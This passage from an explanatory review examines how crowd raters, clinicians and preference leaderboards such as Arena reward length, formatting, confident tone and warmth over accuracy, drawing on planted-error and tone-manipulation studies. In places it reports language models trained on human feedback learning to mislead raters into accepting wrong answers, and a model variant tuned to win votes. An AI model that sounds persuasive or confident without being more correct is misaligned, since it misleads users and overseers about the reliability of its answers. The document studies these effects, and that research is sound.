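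Writing quality is a more likely explanation. Some of the doctors' answers contain typos, abbreviations and abrupt advice. One person asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no and explained that the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a drainage tube. GPT-3 said that surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. A reader without medical training can see that GPT-3's answer is tidy and suitably cautious, but cannot see that it does not address the actual problem.

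The title's claim that people "over trust" AI is harder to establish. Participants rated the accurate AI answers above the less accurate ones, by 0.20 points for trust and 0.26 for completeness, so they may have detected some of the difference. But the two groups of answers were to different questions, and the less accurate ones may have scored lower because the questions were harder or the replies vaguer.

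"Low accuracy" is also a loose category. The physicians could choose yes, maybe or no, and an answer counted as low accuracy if one chose yes and three chose maybe, so some of these answers must have been doubtful rather than wrong. The physicians also knew that AI had written the answers. Three of the four rated AI answers significantly less accurate than doctors' answers, while six other physicians who didn't know the source found no significant difference. Different people did the two sets of ratings, but the result suggests that knowing AI wrote an answer can influence an expert's view of the facts as well as a layperson's view of the sender.

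The experiment is good evidence that laypeople do not reliably give lower ratings to answers that physicians doubt, but weaker evidence that they would trust plainly dangerous advice. It is also limited because none of the participants was ill or had asked the question.

### Patients and experts as judges

Patients seem to understand that a clear answer may be wrong. In *Patients' perception towards large language models in otorhinolaryngology, head and neck surgery*, a survey at one hospital, patients gave language models' answers to health questions a median rating of 5 for comprehensibility and 4 for medical accuracy. They were rating the answers in general, though. Someone with no medical knowledge can suspect that chatbots make mistakes but would struggle to spot one in a particular reply.

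Patients are better placed than clinicians to judge tone, because a clinician can only guess whether a reply would make a worried patient feel cared for. But clinicians did most of the rating in the studies that Hu and colleagues reviewed.

Clinicians are better judges of substance, but Biro's physicians show that expertise doesn't guarantee careful reading, and Shekar's show that it doesn't guarantee impartiality. Hiding the source may not be enough to make evaluators impartial. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* compared advice about medicines, and its evaluators, who had three levels of expertise, recognised the chatbot's answers in 209 of 210 cases. They rated the physicians' answers better, even though these were much shorter (a median of 77 words against 186). Evaluators who know which answers are the machine's could be marking them down for that reason, so this result doesn't measure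 quality alone either.

Experts can at least tell tone and substance apart when the rating form asks about both. Hu and colleagues describe a study in which 13 retinal specialists scored answers to 21 questions about eye disease. Answers that an expert had produced with GPT-4's help scored highest for quality, while GPT-3.5's scored highest for empathy. If the raters had given high marks for everything to the answers they liked, the same answers would have come first on both measures. In another study, on breast reconstruction, medical students rated empathy and surgeons rated accuracy. The chatbots scored higher for empathy and about the same for accuracy. Using separate raters stops a rater's own empathy score from influencing the accuracy score, but a warm reply could still sway the surgeons, and the study's ten questions are too few to reveal a modest difference in accuracy.

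Clinicians' use of the drafts is another kind of evidence. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. The drafts were often rated as highly as clinicians' own replies, or higher, but in real clinics few people used them and nearly all who did edited them first. Low use is hard to interpret on its own. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 health professionals used 19.4% of drafts, but the system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that received no response.

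Hu and colleagues describe a live trial covering 10,679 replies, in which some physicians complained that the drafts had an overly nice tone. In examples from the trial, physicians kept the pleasantries and rewrote the substance.

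## Experiments that plant errors or change the tone of model answers

Shekar and colleagues could not tell whether laypeople had detected the less accurate medical answers, because the accurate answers were to different questions. Researchers can avoid this problem by preparing several answers to the same question and planting the errors themselves, so that they know in advance which answer is worse. They can also have a model answer in a different tone and see whether raters still find the mistakes. Much of the evidence that raters of language models reward style over accuracy goes back to two studies from 2023, one that planted errors and one that changed the tone.

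### Answers with planted errors

Wu and Aji had GPT-4 write twelve answers to each of 40 general questions, such as how to deal with stress. There were six kinds of answer, each written at about 100 words and at about 50. One kind was correct, and three others had one minor factual error, about three minor errors or about three major ones. The last two kinds had correct facts but contained spelling or grammar mistakes, as if a learner of English had written them. Wu and Aji read all the answers and edited those that lacked the intended mistakes.

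The minor errors were mostly invented names and wrong numbers. Some of the major errors were obvious. One answer about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of yoga and flute-playing.

Twelve kinds of answer make 66 pairs, and with 40 questions and both orders of presentation that gives 5,280 comparisons. Wu and Aji had 377 workers on Mechanical Turk judge them, and 20 experts judge a sample of 200. The experts held master's degrees from English-speaking countries but were not specialists in the subjects of the questions. The resulting Elo ratings were:

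| Answer | Crowd, 100 words | Crowd, 50 words | Experts, 100 words | Experts, 50 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 970 | 1162 | 1029 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1002 | 1137 | 964 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 952 | 1024 | 873 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 937 | 892 | 832 |
| Correct, with spelling mistakes | 1041 | 941 | 1138 | 986 |
| Correct, with grammar mistakes | 1015 | 921 | 1108 | 855 |

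In the crowd's Elo ratings, the long answer with major errors is 55 points ahead of the short correct one, which means it would win about 58% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. In the experts' ratings, it is 137 points behind and would win about 31% of the time.

The crowd responded to major errors, but more weakly than to length. Halving the length of a correct answer lowered its score with the crowd by 121 points, while adding several major errors lowered it by 66. With the experts, halving the length lowered the score by 133 points and adding the errors lowered it by 270.

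But length also affects substance. A 50-word answer contains less advice, so someone who picks the longer one may want more information. Grammar mistakes are a better test because they don't change the facts. At full length, the crowd rated answers with major errors 10 points above correct answers with grammar mistakes and 16 points below correct answers with spelling mistakes. A 10-point lead predicts a win only 51% of the time, so the crowd showed little preference between false answers and correct but clumsy ones.

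Small gaps in the table probably mean little. For example, the crowd rated short answers with one minor error 32 points above short answers with none, which is hard to explain as a real preference. The expert ratings are even less precise. Each kind of answer appeared in only about 33 of the experts' comparisons, so by a rough calculation each rating has a standard error of 50 or 60 points. The experts' 270-point penalty for major errors is too large to be chance, but their 137-point preference for the short correct answer is only suggestive.

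Time may explain part of the difference between the two groups. The experts spent about two minutes on each comparison. The crowd workers could answer after 20 seconds, which is less time than most people need to read two 100-word answers, let alone check them.

### Asking about accuracy on its own

Wu and Aji then asked for separate judgements of accuracy, helpfulness and language, which improved GPT-4's performance as a judge. When GPT-4 gave a single verdict, it rated long answers with several minor errors at 1206 and short correct ones at 1096, so the correct answer would win only 35% of the time. When it judged accuracy alone, it rated the long answers at 993 and the short correct ones at 1158, so the correct answer would win 72% of the time.

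The same change made almost no difference to the crowd's judgments. On accuracy alone, the short correct answer would beat the long one with several minor errors 40% of the time, compared with 41% on the single verdict. The crowd also gave short answers almost the same accuracy rating whether they were correct (963) or had several major errors (955).

The experts' accuracy ratings also stayed close to their single verdicts. Wu and Aji take this as a sign that the experts had put accuracy first all along. But the experts rated long correct answers 140 points higher for accuracy than short correct ones, although neither contained errors. The extra detail may have made the long answers seem more accurate, which would be a halo effect.

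The comparison between people and GPT-4 was also uneven. People judged all three qualities on one form, so their opinion of one could easily influence the next. GPT-4 judged each quality in a separate query, without seeing its other verdicts. The experiment therefore shows that adding two questions to the form didn't help the crowd, but it doesn't show what would happen if different people judged each quality.

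### Which errors lower an overall score

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, studied errors that models made on their own rather than errors planted by researchers. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most from four language models and the rest from people. One group of online workers scored each text from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group marked which of ten types of error each text contained.

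Four of the types concern how well the text does its job: refusing a reasonable request, ignoring instructions about format, going off topic, and exceeding a chatbot's scope, for example by offering to make a phone call. Three concern the writing or its effect: poor grammar or spelling, repetition, and harmful or offensive content. The other three are factual errors, self-contradiction, and "inconsistency", meaning the text misrepresents information in the prompt. Inconsistency is the closest to the faults of an AI-polished message, because a summary and an edited email can both misrepresent their source by changing "may" to "will".

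Hosking and colleagues estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall score with a regression of the form

score = c − w₁e₁ − w₂e₂ − … − w₁₀e₁₀

Here c is the predicted score of a text with no marked errors, each e records whether raters marked that error, and each w is the expected drop in the score when they did. The weights come from a Lasso regression, which sets a weight to zero if it adds too little to the prediction. Six error types kept a nonzero weight. Refusal had the largest, while factual errors and inconsistency had much smaller ones. The types whose weights fell to zero were also the rarest, so the result doesn't show that people are indifferent to harmful content or bad grammar.

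A low weight for factual errors could mean that raters don't mind them or that they don't notice them. Suppose every rater who notices a false statement takes off two points, but only one in five notices it. The average drop is then 0.4 points, even though every rater cares about accuracy. In the earlier formula, the weight combines b, the penalty for a noticed fault, with d, the share of faults that raters notice. Everyone can see a refusal, so d is close to 1 for refusals. Agreement between raters was highest for refusal (0.94, where 1 is perfect) and lowest for factual errors (0.64), which fits the explanation that raters don't always notice factual errors.

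Hosking and colleagues also tested whether raters could keep the ten error types apart. They replaced a model's answer to one prompt with its answer to another, so a question about sloe gin might come with a description of a rucksack. Raters should mark such an answer as irrelevant and inconsistent. They should not find more factual errors or self-contradictions in it, because the swap doesn't change its text and the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. Raters nevertheless marked both errors more often in mismatched answers.

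This looks like a halo effect, though some raters may instead have misunderstood the criterion, since a description of the wrong product is false if you read it as a description of the right one. Inattention is unlikely, because raters scored the mismatched answer lower than the other one over 97% of the time. Marks for repetition, refusal and format did not rise, so raters could tell some types of error apart. They had the most trouble with accuracy, which takes more effort to check.

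### How assertive wording affected error detection

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues changed the tone. They gave five models hidden instructions to answer cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable. Two other instructions asked for simple or complex language. Crowd workers marked errors in 1,500 answers, and Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves, to estimate the true rates. After they removed refusals, the rates of factual error were:

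| Tone | Marked by the crowd | Found by Hosking and colleagues | Crowd rate as a share of theirs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

Hosking and colleagues found the most errors in the assertive answers, where the crowd found the fewest. The last column, a rough estimate of d, falls from over a half to under a tenth as the tone becomes more assertive. For inconsistency with the prompt, the same calculation gives 58%, 33% and 13%. Language complexity had no comparable effect on how many factual errors the crowd reported.

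The estimates of d are probably too high because they assume that every error the crowd marked was real. They also depend on small numbers. The percentages are consistent with 6 errors in 48 cautious answers and 14 in 57 assertive ones, so the true error rates may have been the same. Even then, the crowd would have marked about three times as many errors in the cautious answers.

The larger problem is that the instructions changed more than the tone. Cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims, and 24% of them were refusals, compared with 3.5% of the answers with no instruction. One cautious answer to a question about making sloe gin explained how to make ordinary gin instead. Professed ignorance may also prompt raters to look for mistakes and mark some that aren't there. The results are good evidence that raters flag fewer errors in assertive answers, but they don't show how much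 of the difference would remain if the answers made the same claims.

Raters were told to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. They earned £0.60 per pair of answers, and typical pay came to more than £13 an hour, so most spent less than three minutes on a pair. That is enough time to look up a date or two, but not to verify both answers. People with so little time have to choose which claims to check, and a confident tone may make a claim seem less in need of checking.

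An AI tool that edits messages could cause a similar problem. If readers scrutinize assertive sentences less, an edit like the one that deleted a student's "perhaps" could make them less likely to question the claims that remain.

### Why the correlation with quality is not proof of bias

Hosking and colleagues also had a third group rate how assertive each answer was. These ratings correlated at 0.68 with overall quality scores, so either one accounts for about 46% of the variation in the other. A bias towards assertive answers would produce such a correlation, but so would a model that writes more assertively when its answers are correct. People might also perceive an answer as more assertive because it is good. Hosking and colleagues say they can't determine whether assertiveness affects the quality scores or the reverse.

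The wording of the question makes a bias even harder to infer. Raters answered "How assertive and persuasive is the response?", and an accurate, well-explained answer should be persuasive, so a high score might reflect the quality of the argument rather than the tone.

The instructions are better evidence because the researchers controlled them. Assertive answers scored slightly higher for quality than answers written without special instructions, and cautious answers scored lowest. But the cautious answers were often less useful, so they may have deserved their low scores.

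Hosking and colleagues also tentatively suggest that training on human feedback raised Llama 2's assertiveness more than its quality. Its developers had trained it on a large amount of human feedback, and it sounded more assertive than other models whose answers received the same quality scores. But Llama 2 also differed from those models in its design and other training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of feedback. Command, made by Cohere, where Blunsom and Bartolo worked, sounded the least assertive for its quality, although Cohere had also fine-tuned it on preference scores.

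Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran a better test in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by studying the effect of training on human feedback itself. People had three to ten minutes to judge whether an answer was correct. After the training, the models were better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about long texts and 18.3% on programming problems. This supports the concern that such training can make errors harder to detect. It doesn't show that assertiveness was responsible, because better-chosen evidence or harder-to-read code can also make a wrong answer more convincing.

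### Later experiments with confident and warm answers

No one seems to have directly rerun either 2023 design with current models, but later studies have tested parts of the effect with better control over the wording. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had models present the same answers in nine ways, combining three levels of stated confidence ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") with a long explanation, a short one or none. The shortest versions, such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]", differed in little besides the stated confidence.

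Steyvers and colleagues asked participants to estimate the chance that each model answer was correct. More confident wording raised the estimates for all three models tested (GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o), and so did longer explanations. The extra length did not help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. The probability that a randomly chosen correct answer got a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation, where 0.5 is chance.

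With the models' ordinary explanations, people scored about 0.6 on this measure, while the models' internal probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78. The internal probabilities thus contained information about reliability that the models' wording did not convey. When Steyvers and colleagues selected only the cases in which the stated confidence matched the internal probability, people distinguished right from wrong answers better. Trusting a confident answer is therefore reasonable if the confidence indicates that the answer is likely to be correct. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, the confidence came from a hidden instruction, so it gave no information about whether the answer was correct.

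A model's confident wording is often a poor guide to whether its answer is correct. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, asked models to express their certainty while answering test questions in five languages. GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong about 15% of the time, only slightly less often than its other answers. For two Llama models, 39% and 49% of strongly worded answers were wrong, and accuracy did not vary with the wording.

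Rathi and colleagues also showed people a difficult geography question and only the opening of an answer, such as "I think it's...". Participants chose whether to rely on the model or look up the answer. They relied heavily on confident openings and less on hedged ones. Because the answer itself was missing, only the wording could explain this difference. The task did not test whether people could find a mistake in an answer.

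Rathi and colleagues describe earlier research in which people relied on plain statements even more than on emphatic ones. Models rarely express uncertainty unless asked, so their answers can discourage checking even when they don't sound boastful.

Hedges help people reject an AI's errors if they are attached to the errors. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a joint task in which researchers added hedges to exactly the AI contributions that were wrong. Acceptance of these errors fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of correct contributions hardly changed (79% to 74%). When the AI's own uncertainty determined where the hedges went, 13 of the 42 hedges fell on correct contributions, and hedging had no significant benefit. The first condition included only 36 errors, so the size of its benefit is uncertain.

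Warmth may have an effect of its own. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six difficult questions, each with an answer from GPT-4.1 already on the screen. Half the answers were wrong. For some participants, the chatbot had rewritten the neutral answers in a warm style, with emojis, the opening "Amazing question!" and an offer to explore the topic further. Everyone could search the web, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

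This design keeps the content more constant than Hosking and colleagues' did. When the chatbot was wrong, the odds that participants chose its answer were about twice as high in the warm condition (p = 0.030), but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 1.1 to 3.9. Participants' accuracy on the same questions was not significantly lower (p = 0.347). Both results can be true because each question had three wrong options. Warmth might lead someone to pick the chatbot's wrong answer instead of another wrong one, which would raise agreement without changing accuracy.

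Warmth had nearly the same estimated effect on agreement when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong, although the result for right answers narrowly missed significance. Warmth also made no significant difference to whether people consulted other sources. So it may have made people more willing to agree in general, without affecting their ability to recognise errors. Yazan and colleagues also adjusted the estimates for participants' trust in chatbots and for how hard participants thought each question was for the chatbot. They measured both after participants had seen the answers, so if the warm style influenced these opinions, the adjustment could distort the estimated effect of warmth.

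Yazan and colleagues had planned to use questions on which voters had called both models' answers bad, but found that newer models could answer most of them. As models improve, raters will see fewer errors, and the remaining ones may be harder to find. A lower error rate doesn't show that raters have become less susceptible to tone.

### Paid raters, practice and help with checking

Wu and Aji recommend caution with crowd workers, and later research supports them. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) reviewed 108 error annotations by crowd workers and judged only 45.3% correct, about the same share as for language models, even though the workers had passed a qualification task. If crowd workers in other studies wrongly mark errors that often, they find even fewer of the real errors than the raw rates imply.

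The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) tended to skim and match keywords, and they became less likely to verify details once an answer seemed useful and on topic. This is an interpretation of their scores and comments, not an experimental result, but it describes how a favourable first impression could stop people from checking.

Crowd workers also differ from experts in how they rate tone. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), crowd workers rated supportive messages more generously than trained experts did, and the median agreement between the two groups was only 0.33. A high empathy rating from a crowd may partly reflect a lower standard, though experts aren't necessarily right about what a distressed person would find comforting.

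Better working conditions can improve fact-checking considerably. For *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind asked paid raters to check 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's language model. Raters could search online and only had to decide whether one sentence at a time was accurate. They were right 75.1% of the time, a majority vote among several raters 80.6%, and an AI fact-checker 87.7%. These figures count correct verdicts on true sentences as well as false ones, so they are not estimates of d and don't show what share of the errors raters caught.

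Jain and colleagues gave human raters the 280 sentences about which the AI was least confident, because people judged these more reliably than the AI did, and tested different kinds of help. Search results and quotations from web pages raised individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped raters when the AI was right but made them do worse than unassisted raters when it was wrong. So a persuasive explanation from the assistant can mislead raters, much as a persuasive answer can. The best combination reached 91.3% accuracy by using the AI's judgments on the sentences it was confident about and the majority judgment of raters given search results and quotations on the rest.

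Raters also improved with practice. In a later round, unassisted raters from the same pool were right 82.7% of the time on the full set. Evidence from the AI no longer made a significant difference on the hard sentences, and showing its full reasoning, verdicts and confidence made raters less accurate.

Jain and colleagues did not vary the tone of the sentences. Raters who look up every claim have less reason to judge it by how confident it sounds, so practice and evidence might well reduce the effect that Hosking and colleagues found. To test this, researchers could give practised raters assertive and cautious versions of the same false claims, with the same evidence for each.

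## Preference votes between models and statistical corrections for style

Nobody checks the answers on a public comparison site, so its operators, unlike researchers who plant errors, don't know which answer is worse. If voters favour long or neatly formatted answers, a developer can move a model up the rankings just by changing how its answers look. Since August 2024, Arena's operators have tried to correct for this by counting a few features of each answer's style, estimating how strongly those features sway the vote, and removing that effect from the ranking.

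### How style control works

In the plain Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds that voters prefer model A to model B (the natural logarithm of the odds) equal the difference between the two models' strengths, s_A − s_B. Style control adds a term for each feature:

log-odds that A beats B = (s_A − s_B) + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃ + w₄z₄

Each z is the difference between the two answers in one feature, such as length, headings, lists or bold text, and each w is that feature's weight. A regression on all the votes estimates the strengths and weights together. The ranking uses only the strengths, which predict how often A would win if both answers had the same length and formatting.

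LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, introduced the method in a post called *Does style matter?* (2024). For each feature, the group divided the difference between the two answers by their total. A gap of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) therefore scores 0.02 between answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 between answers of 40 and 20. The group then rescaled these scores to make the weights comparable.

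Length had by far the largest weight, at 0.249, followed by lists (0.031), headings (0.024) and bold text (0.019). If one unit is a standard deviation, as is usual, a one-unit advantage in length raises the chance of winning an otherwise even contest from 50% to 56%, and the same advantage in lists raises it to 51%.

Suppose voters prefer model A to model B 55% of the time. The log-odds are ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20, so A ranks higher. But A's answers are ahead by 1.2 units in length and by one unit in each of the other features. With the weights rounded, style contributes

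0.25 × 1.2 + 0.03 + 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.37

The difference in strength is therefore 0.20 − 0.37 = −0.17. With equal length and formatting, voters would prefer A 46% of the time, so B moves above A. On Arena's rating scale, A's lead of 35 points becomes a deficit of about 30.

The weights are estimated from variation in the answers. If A's answers were always longer than B's by the same amount, votes between the two could not show whether A won because its answers were longer or because they were better in other ways. In practice, A sometimes gives short answers, and if it wins less often with those, the estimated weight of length goes up.

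### Which models moved

Before the correction, five well-known models shared sixth place in the overall ranking, which allowed ties. Style control separated them:

| Model | No correction | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (experimental) | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
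| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

Claude 3 Opus also rose, from 16th to 10th, and the leading model, a version of GPT-4o, stayed first. Llama 3.1 405B kept the same overall rank and rose only from fourth to third on hard prompts, although LMSYS wrote that it rose substantially.

The post opened with the question of why GPT-4o mini did so well and Claude so badly when people's experience suggested otherwise. The corrected ranking fits that experience better, which is encouraging but doesn't validate the method, since users' impressions of Claude could also be wrong.

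A feature's weight also depends on which other features are in the regression. When LMSYS corrected for formatting but not length, the weight of lists was 0.111. Including length reduced it to 0.031, so nearly three quarters of the apparent effect of lists arose because answers with more lists also tend to be longer. Any omitted feature can distort the other weights in the same way.

### Adding tone to the formula

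In April 2025 the site, by then called LMArena, tried adding tone to its statistical correction for style. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* used a Gemini model to label the tone of the chatbot's side of each conversation on a five-point scale from "very negative" to "very positive", and also counted emojis. The weights were 0.029 for a very positive tone, 0.015 for positive, −0.026 for neutral and −0.043 for negative. Emojis had almost no effect, and length still had a weight of 0.238.

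Without any correction, the effect of tone looks much larger. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. These percentages don't account for which model wrote each answer, and the models that wrote more positive answers may have been better. Length also plays a part, since the weight for a very positive tone rose from 0.029 to 0.042 when LMArena left length and formatting out of the regression.

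Arena interprets the results as a general preference for emotional expressiveness, because neutral answers lost to every other tone except negative. That may be right, but refusals can sound neutral or mildly negative, and they would lose whatever their tone. Oddly, very negative answers beat negative ones 65% of the time, perhaps because some users ask a chatbot to insult them and prefer one that does it properly.

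Correcting for tone as well as format moved Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick down and Claude 3.7 up. LMArena had already said, in a statement reproduced on Willison's blog (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental Maverick was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena also published more than 2,000 of that version's contests, added the version Meta had released to the public, and changed its policies.

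### How Arena ranks models now

LMArena announced that it would soon add sentiment control, a correction for tone, to every category. Its *Leaderboard Changelog*, which starts in July 2025, has no entry for it. Its public archive of past leaderboards lists versions with and without style control for text, vision, search and documents, but none that corrects for sentiment. Sentiment control therefore seems to have remained an experiment.

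Style control became standard on some leaderboards, but in August 2025 Arena returned its leaderboard for models that search the web to plain Bradley–Terry scores by default, because style affected those votes differently. The style weights therefore differ between kinds of use. Even within ordinary chat, a single weight for length averages over people who want a full explanation and people who want a one-line answer.

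Arena made another correction in May 2026, after it began turning some ordinary chats into contests between two models. Voters in these contests favoured the answer on the left, and they also favoured models from the company whose model had replied earlier in the chat. Arena added a term for each bias to the same formula. The correction for position is much safer than the one for length, because an answer's place on the screen is unrelated to its content.

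According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a model now needs at least 1,000 votes before it joins the ranking. The regression gives less weight to pairs of models that are compared often, so that they don't dominate. Companies may also test several unreleased variants anonymously and see the results in private, which lets them choose the one voters like best. If a company later releases a variant tested this way, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

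Arena gives each model a unique rank and a "rank spread", the range of ranks that the confidence intervals allow. In one text ranking, a Google model led with a score of 1526 ± 7 and an Anthropic model followed with 1516 ± 7. The intervals overlap, so the leader's rank spread is first to second. These intervals reflect uncertainty from the limited number of votes, but not uncertainty about whether length and formatting were the right things to correct for.

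Since June 2026, Arena has also ranked models on longer tasks by signs of success or failure, such as whether users download the resulting files or express disapproval. Other companies have copied the original approach, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival site with its own style control.

### When clinicians vote

Arena's voters may lack the expertise to judge an answer, which could make them rely more on its presentation. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) restricted voting to clinicians. They asked their own medical questions and compared answers from two of twelve models. By November 2025, 357 clinicians had cast 1,571 votes, spending a median of 55 seconds on each pair of answers.

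The regression included five style features:

| Feature | Weight | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 0.631 | 0.297 to 1.008 |
| Lists | −0.399 | −0.751 to −0.053 |
| Length | 0.118 | −0.073 to 0.322 |
| Citations present | 0.113 | −0.096 to 0.316 |
| Headings | 0.085 | −0.057 to 0.219 |

Taken literally, one standard deviation more bold text raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 65%, and one standard deviation more lists lowers it from 50% to 40%. It would be odd for clinicians to like bold text but dislike lists, and the way the researchers counted them may explain this result. They counted an asterisk followed by a space as a list item, but the code for bold text ends in two asterisks, usually followed by a space. Many bold phrases would therefore count as list items too, and the negative weight for lists may partly offset an inflated weight for bold.

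Wu and colleagues conclude that length does not contribute meaningfully once other factors are in the model. Preferred answers were longer, with a median of 4,386 characters against 3,804, but the weight on length was not statistically significant. Its confidence interval includes both zero and Arena's weight of 0.249, so if the two scales are comparable, there were too few votes to tell whether clinicians care about length as much as Arena's voters do or not at all.

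The ratings with and without style control had a correlation of 0.96, which the researchers take as evidence that style does not drive the ranking. However, with style control, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking fell from first to third and Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from second to first. The margins of error are roughly 50 points, so neither order is secure.

A correlation also doesn't reflect changes in the size of the gaps between models. With style control, the gap between the best and worst models shrank from 257 points to 178, excluding one model with very few votes and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is missing from the full list of ratings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the lowest-rated of the remaining models, gained 50 points, while Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking lost 46. Some of this shrinkage may come from regularisation, which pulls estimates in the style-controlled regression towards each other. If none of it does,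 presentation accounted for nearly a third of the gap, even though the order of the models stayed much the same.

Clinicians gave reasons for 153 votes. They mentioned depth and detail in about a third of these and accuracy in about a fifth. This doesn't mean that they valued detail more, because they couldn't use accuracy to choose between two correct answers. Some did check accuracy, and one noticed a reference that did not exist. The researchers still warn that voters may prefer a wrong answer if it is persuasive enough.

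### Predicting votes without reading the answers

In *Style over Substance: A Shortcut Audit of Emotion-Description Preference Evaluation* (July 2026), Yang, Ma and colleagues tested how far preference votes depend on content. They studied EmoPrefer, a dataset of choices by people who watched a video clip, read two AI-written descriptions of the emotions in it, and picked the more accurate one. Developers use the dataset to test whether AI judges can predict these choices.

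The researchers trained a simple predictor using only the length of each description and which of seven AI systems had written it. On 1,625 pairs, it scored 65.8 on a measure where guessing gives about 50. A trained judge given the text of the descriptions scored 66.5, and one also given the video and audio scored 66.8. Length contributed little to the simple predictor, which scored 65.5 with the system's identity alone and 56.1 with length alone.

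The trained judges were not told which system had written a description, but a simple word-counting program could identify the system from the writing style 99.5% of the time. On the 552 pairs where people had chosen the description from the generally less popular system, the trained judges still chose the more popular system's description 63% to 80% of the time.

This is good evidence that the judges had learned which systems people tend to prefer and little about the videos, but it is weaker evidence about the people themselves. A predictor given only the name of the system that wrote each text is essentially a Bradley–Terry ranking, and it will do well whenever some systems win more often than others. The systems' win rates ranged from 32% to 79%. The most successful systems may have had the most appealing style or described the emotions most accurately.

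The human labels therefore can't show whether people checked the descriptions against the video. Choices against the usual favourite may reflect something in those descriptions, but some could be careless, since only one person labelled each pair. Yang and colleagues recommend using several raters, matching descriptions for length, and balancing each pairing of systems so that neither wins more often.

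The researchers also trained a judge to produce a content score that barely correlated with length or with a system's win rate. The version that read only the descriptions scored 50.5, no better than guessing. Either it detected nothing in the descriptions that predicted people's choices, or the procedure removed real quality along with style, a possibility the researchers acknowledge.

### Whether the correction removes quality

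Style control on Arena has the same problem. A longer answer may contain more useful information, and a numbered list may be the best way to give instructions. If voters cared only about how many useful points an answer makes, a regression that counts tokens but not points would still give length a positive weight, because answers with more points tend to be longer. Style control would then lower the ranking of models that make more useful points. LMSYS admits this and gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better.

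Leaving the votes uncorrected is also a problem, because at least part of the advantage of length is undeserved. Wu and Aji's crowd workers rated long answers with major errors above short correct ones. Participants in a study by Steyvers and colleagues had more confidence in longer explanations, though these did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. A ranking that does not correct for length rewards developers who pad their answers, and the Maverick episode suggests that some developers will tune a model for votes if the ranking rewards it.

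The fair ranking lies somewhere between the uncorrected and corrected rankings if longer answers tend to contain more substance, because the full correction then removes too much and no correction removes too little. But if the extra length is mostly padding that crowds out useful points, the estimated weight understates voters' preference for length, and even the corrected ranking places wordy models too high. It isn't possible to tell from votes alone which is the case.

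An experiment could settle the question for formatting. Arena could show half of its voters an answer with bold text and headings, and the other half the same words without them. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of this kind. Length is harder to test because a shorter answer can't have the same words. Researchers would have to check that the shorter answer still made the same points, which means measuring substance directly.

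### Warmth, confidence and truth

Style control can correct only for features that someone has measured. If one model always writes more warmly than another and voters like the warmth, the benefit counts toward its estimated strength, except for any part that the correction for length removes because warm phrases add words. The same is true of confidence. Even LMArena's experiment with tone covered only positive and negative sentiment, and "I am certain" and "I think" can both be labeled "neutral".

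Style can affect an automated judge's preferences even when researchers vary it separately from length. For *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to make them wordier or more concise, easier or harder to read, more or less confident, and warmer or colder. Without instructions about a user's preferences, reward models favoured wordy and confident answers. A correction for length would not remove the effect of confidence, although this evidence concerns models that stand in for human raters, not Arena's voters.

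Both versions of the manager's email are 32 words long and have no headings, lists or bold text. If people voted on them as two answers, the style terms would be practically zero, so style control would not change the result, despite the missing deadline.

Measuring tone would not solve this either, because a tone label does not show whether an answer is true. One of LMArena's examples of a negative answer responds to a puzzle about Sally, who has three brothers with two sisters each. The chatbot complains about the wording and answers that Sally has seven sisters, when she has one. In the "very negative" example, the chatbot calls the user's question nonsense and correctly answers that nobody has ever transported Egypt across the Golden Gate Bridge.

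## Training models to sound warmer, and what happens to accuracy

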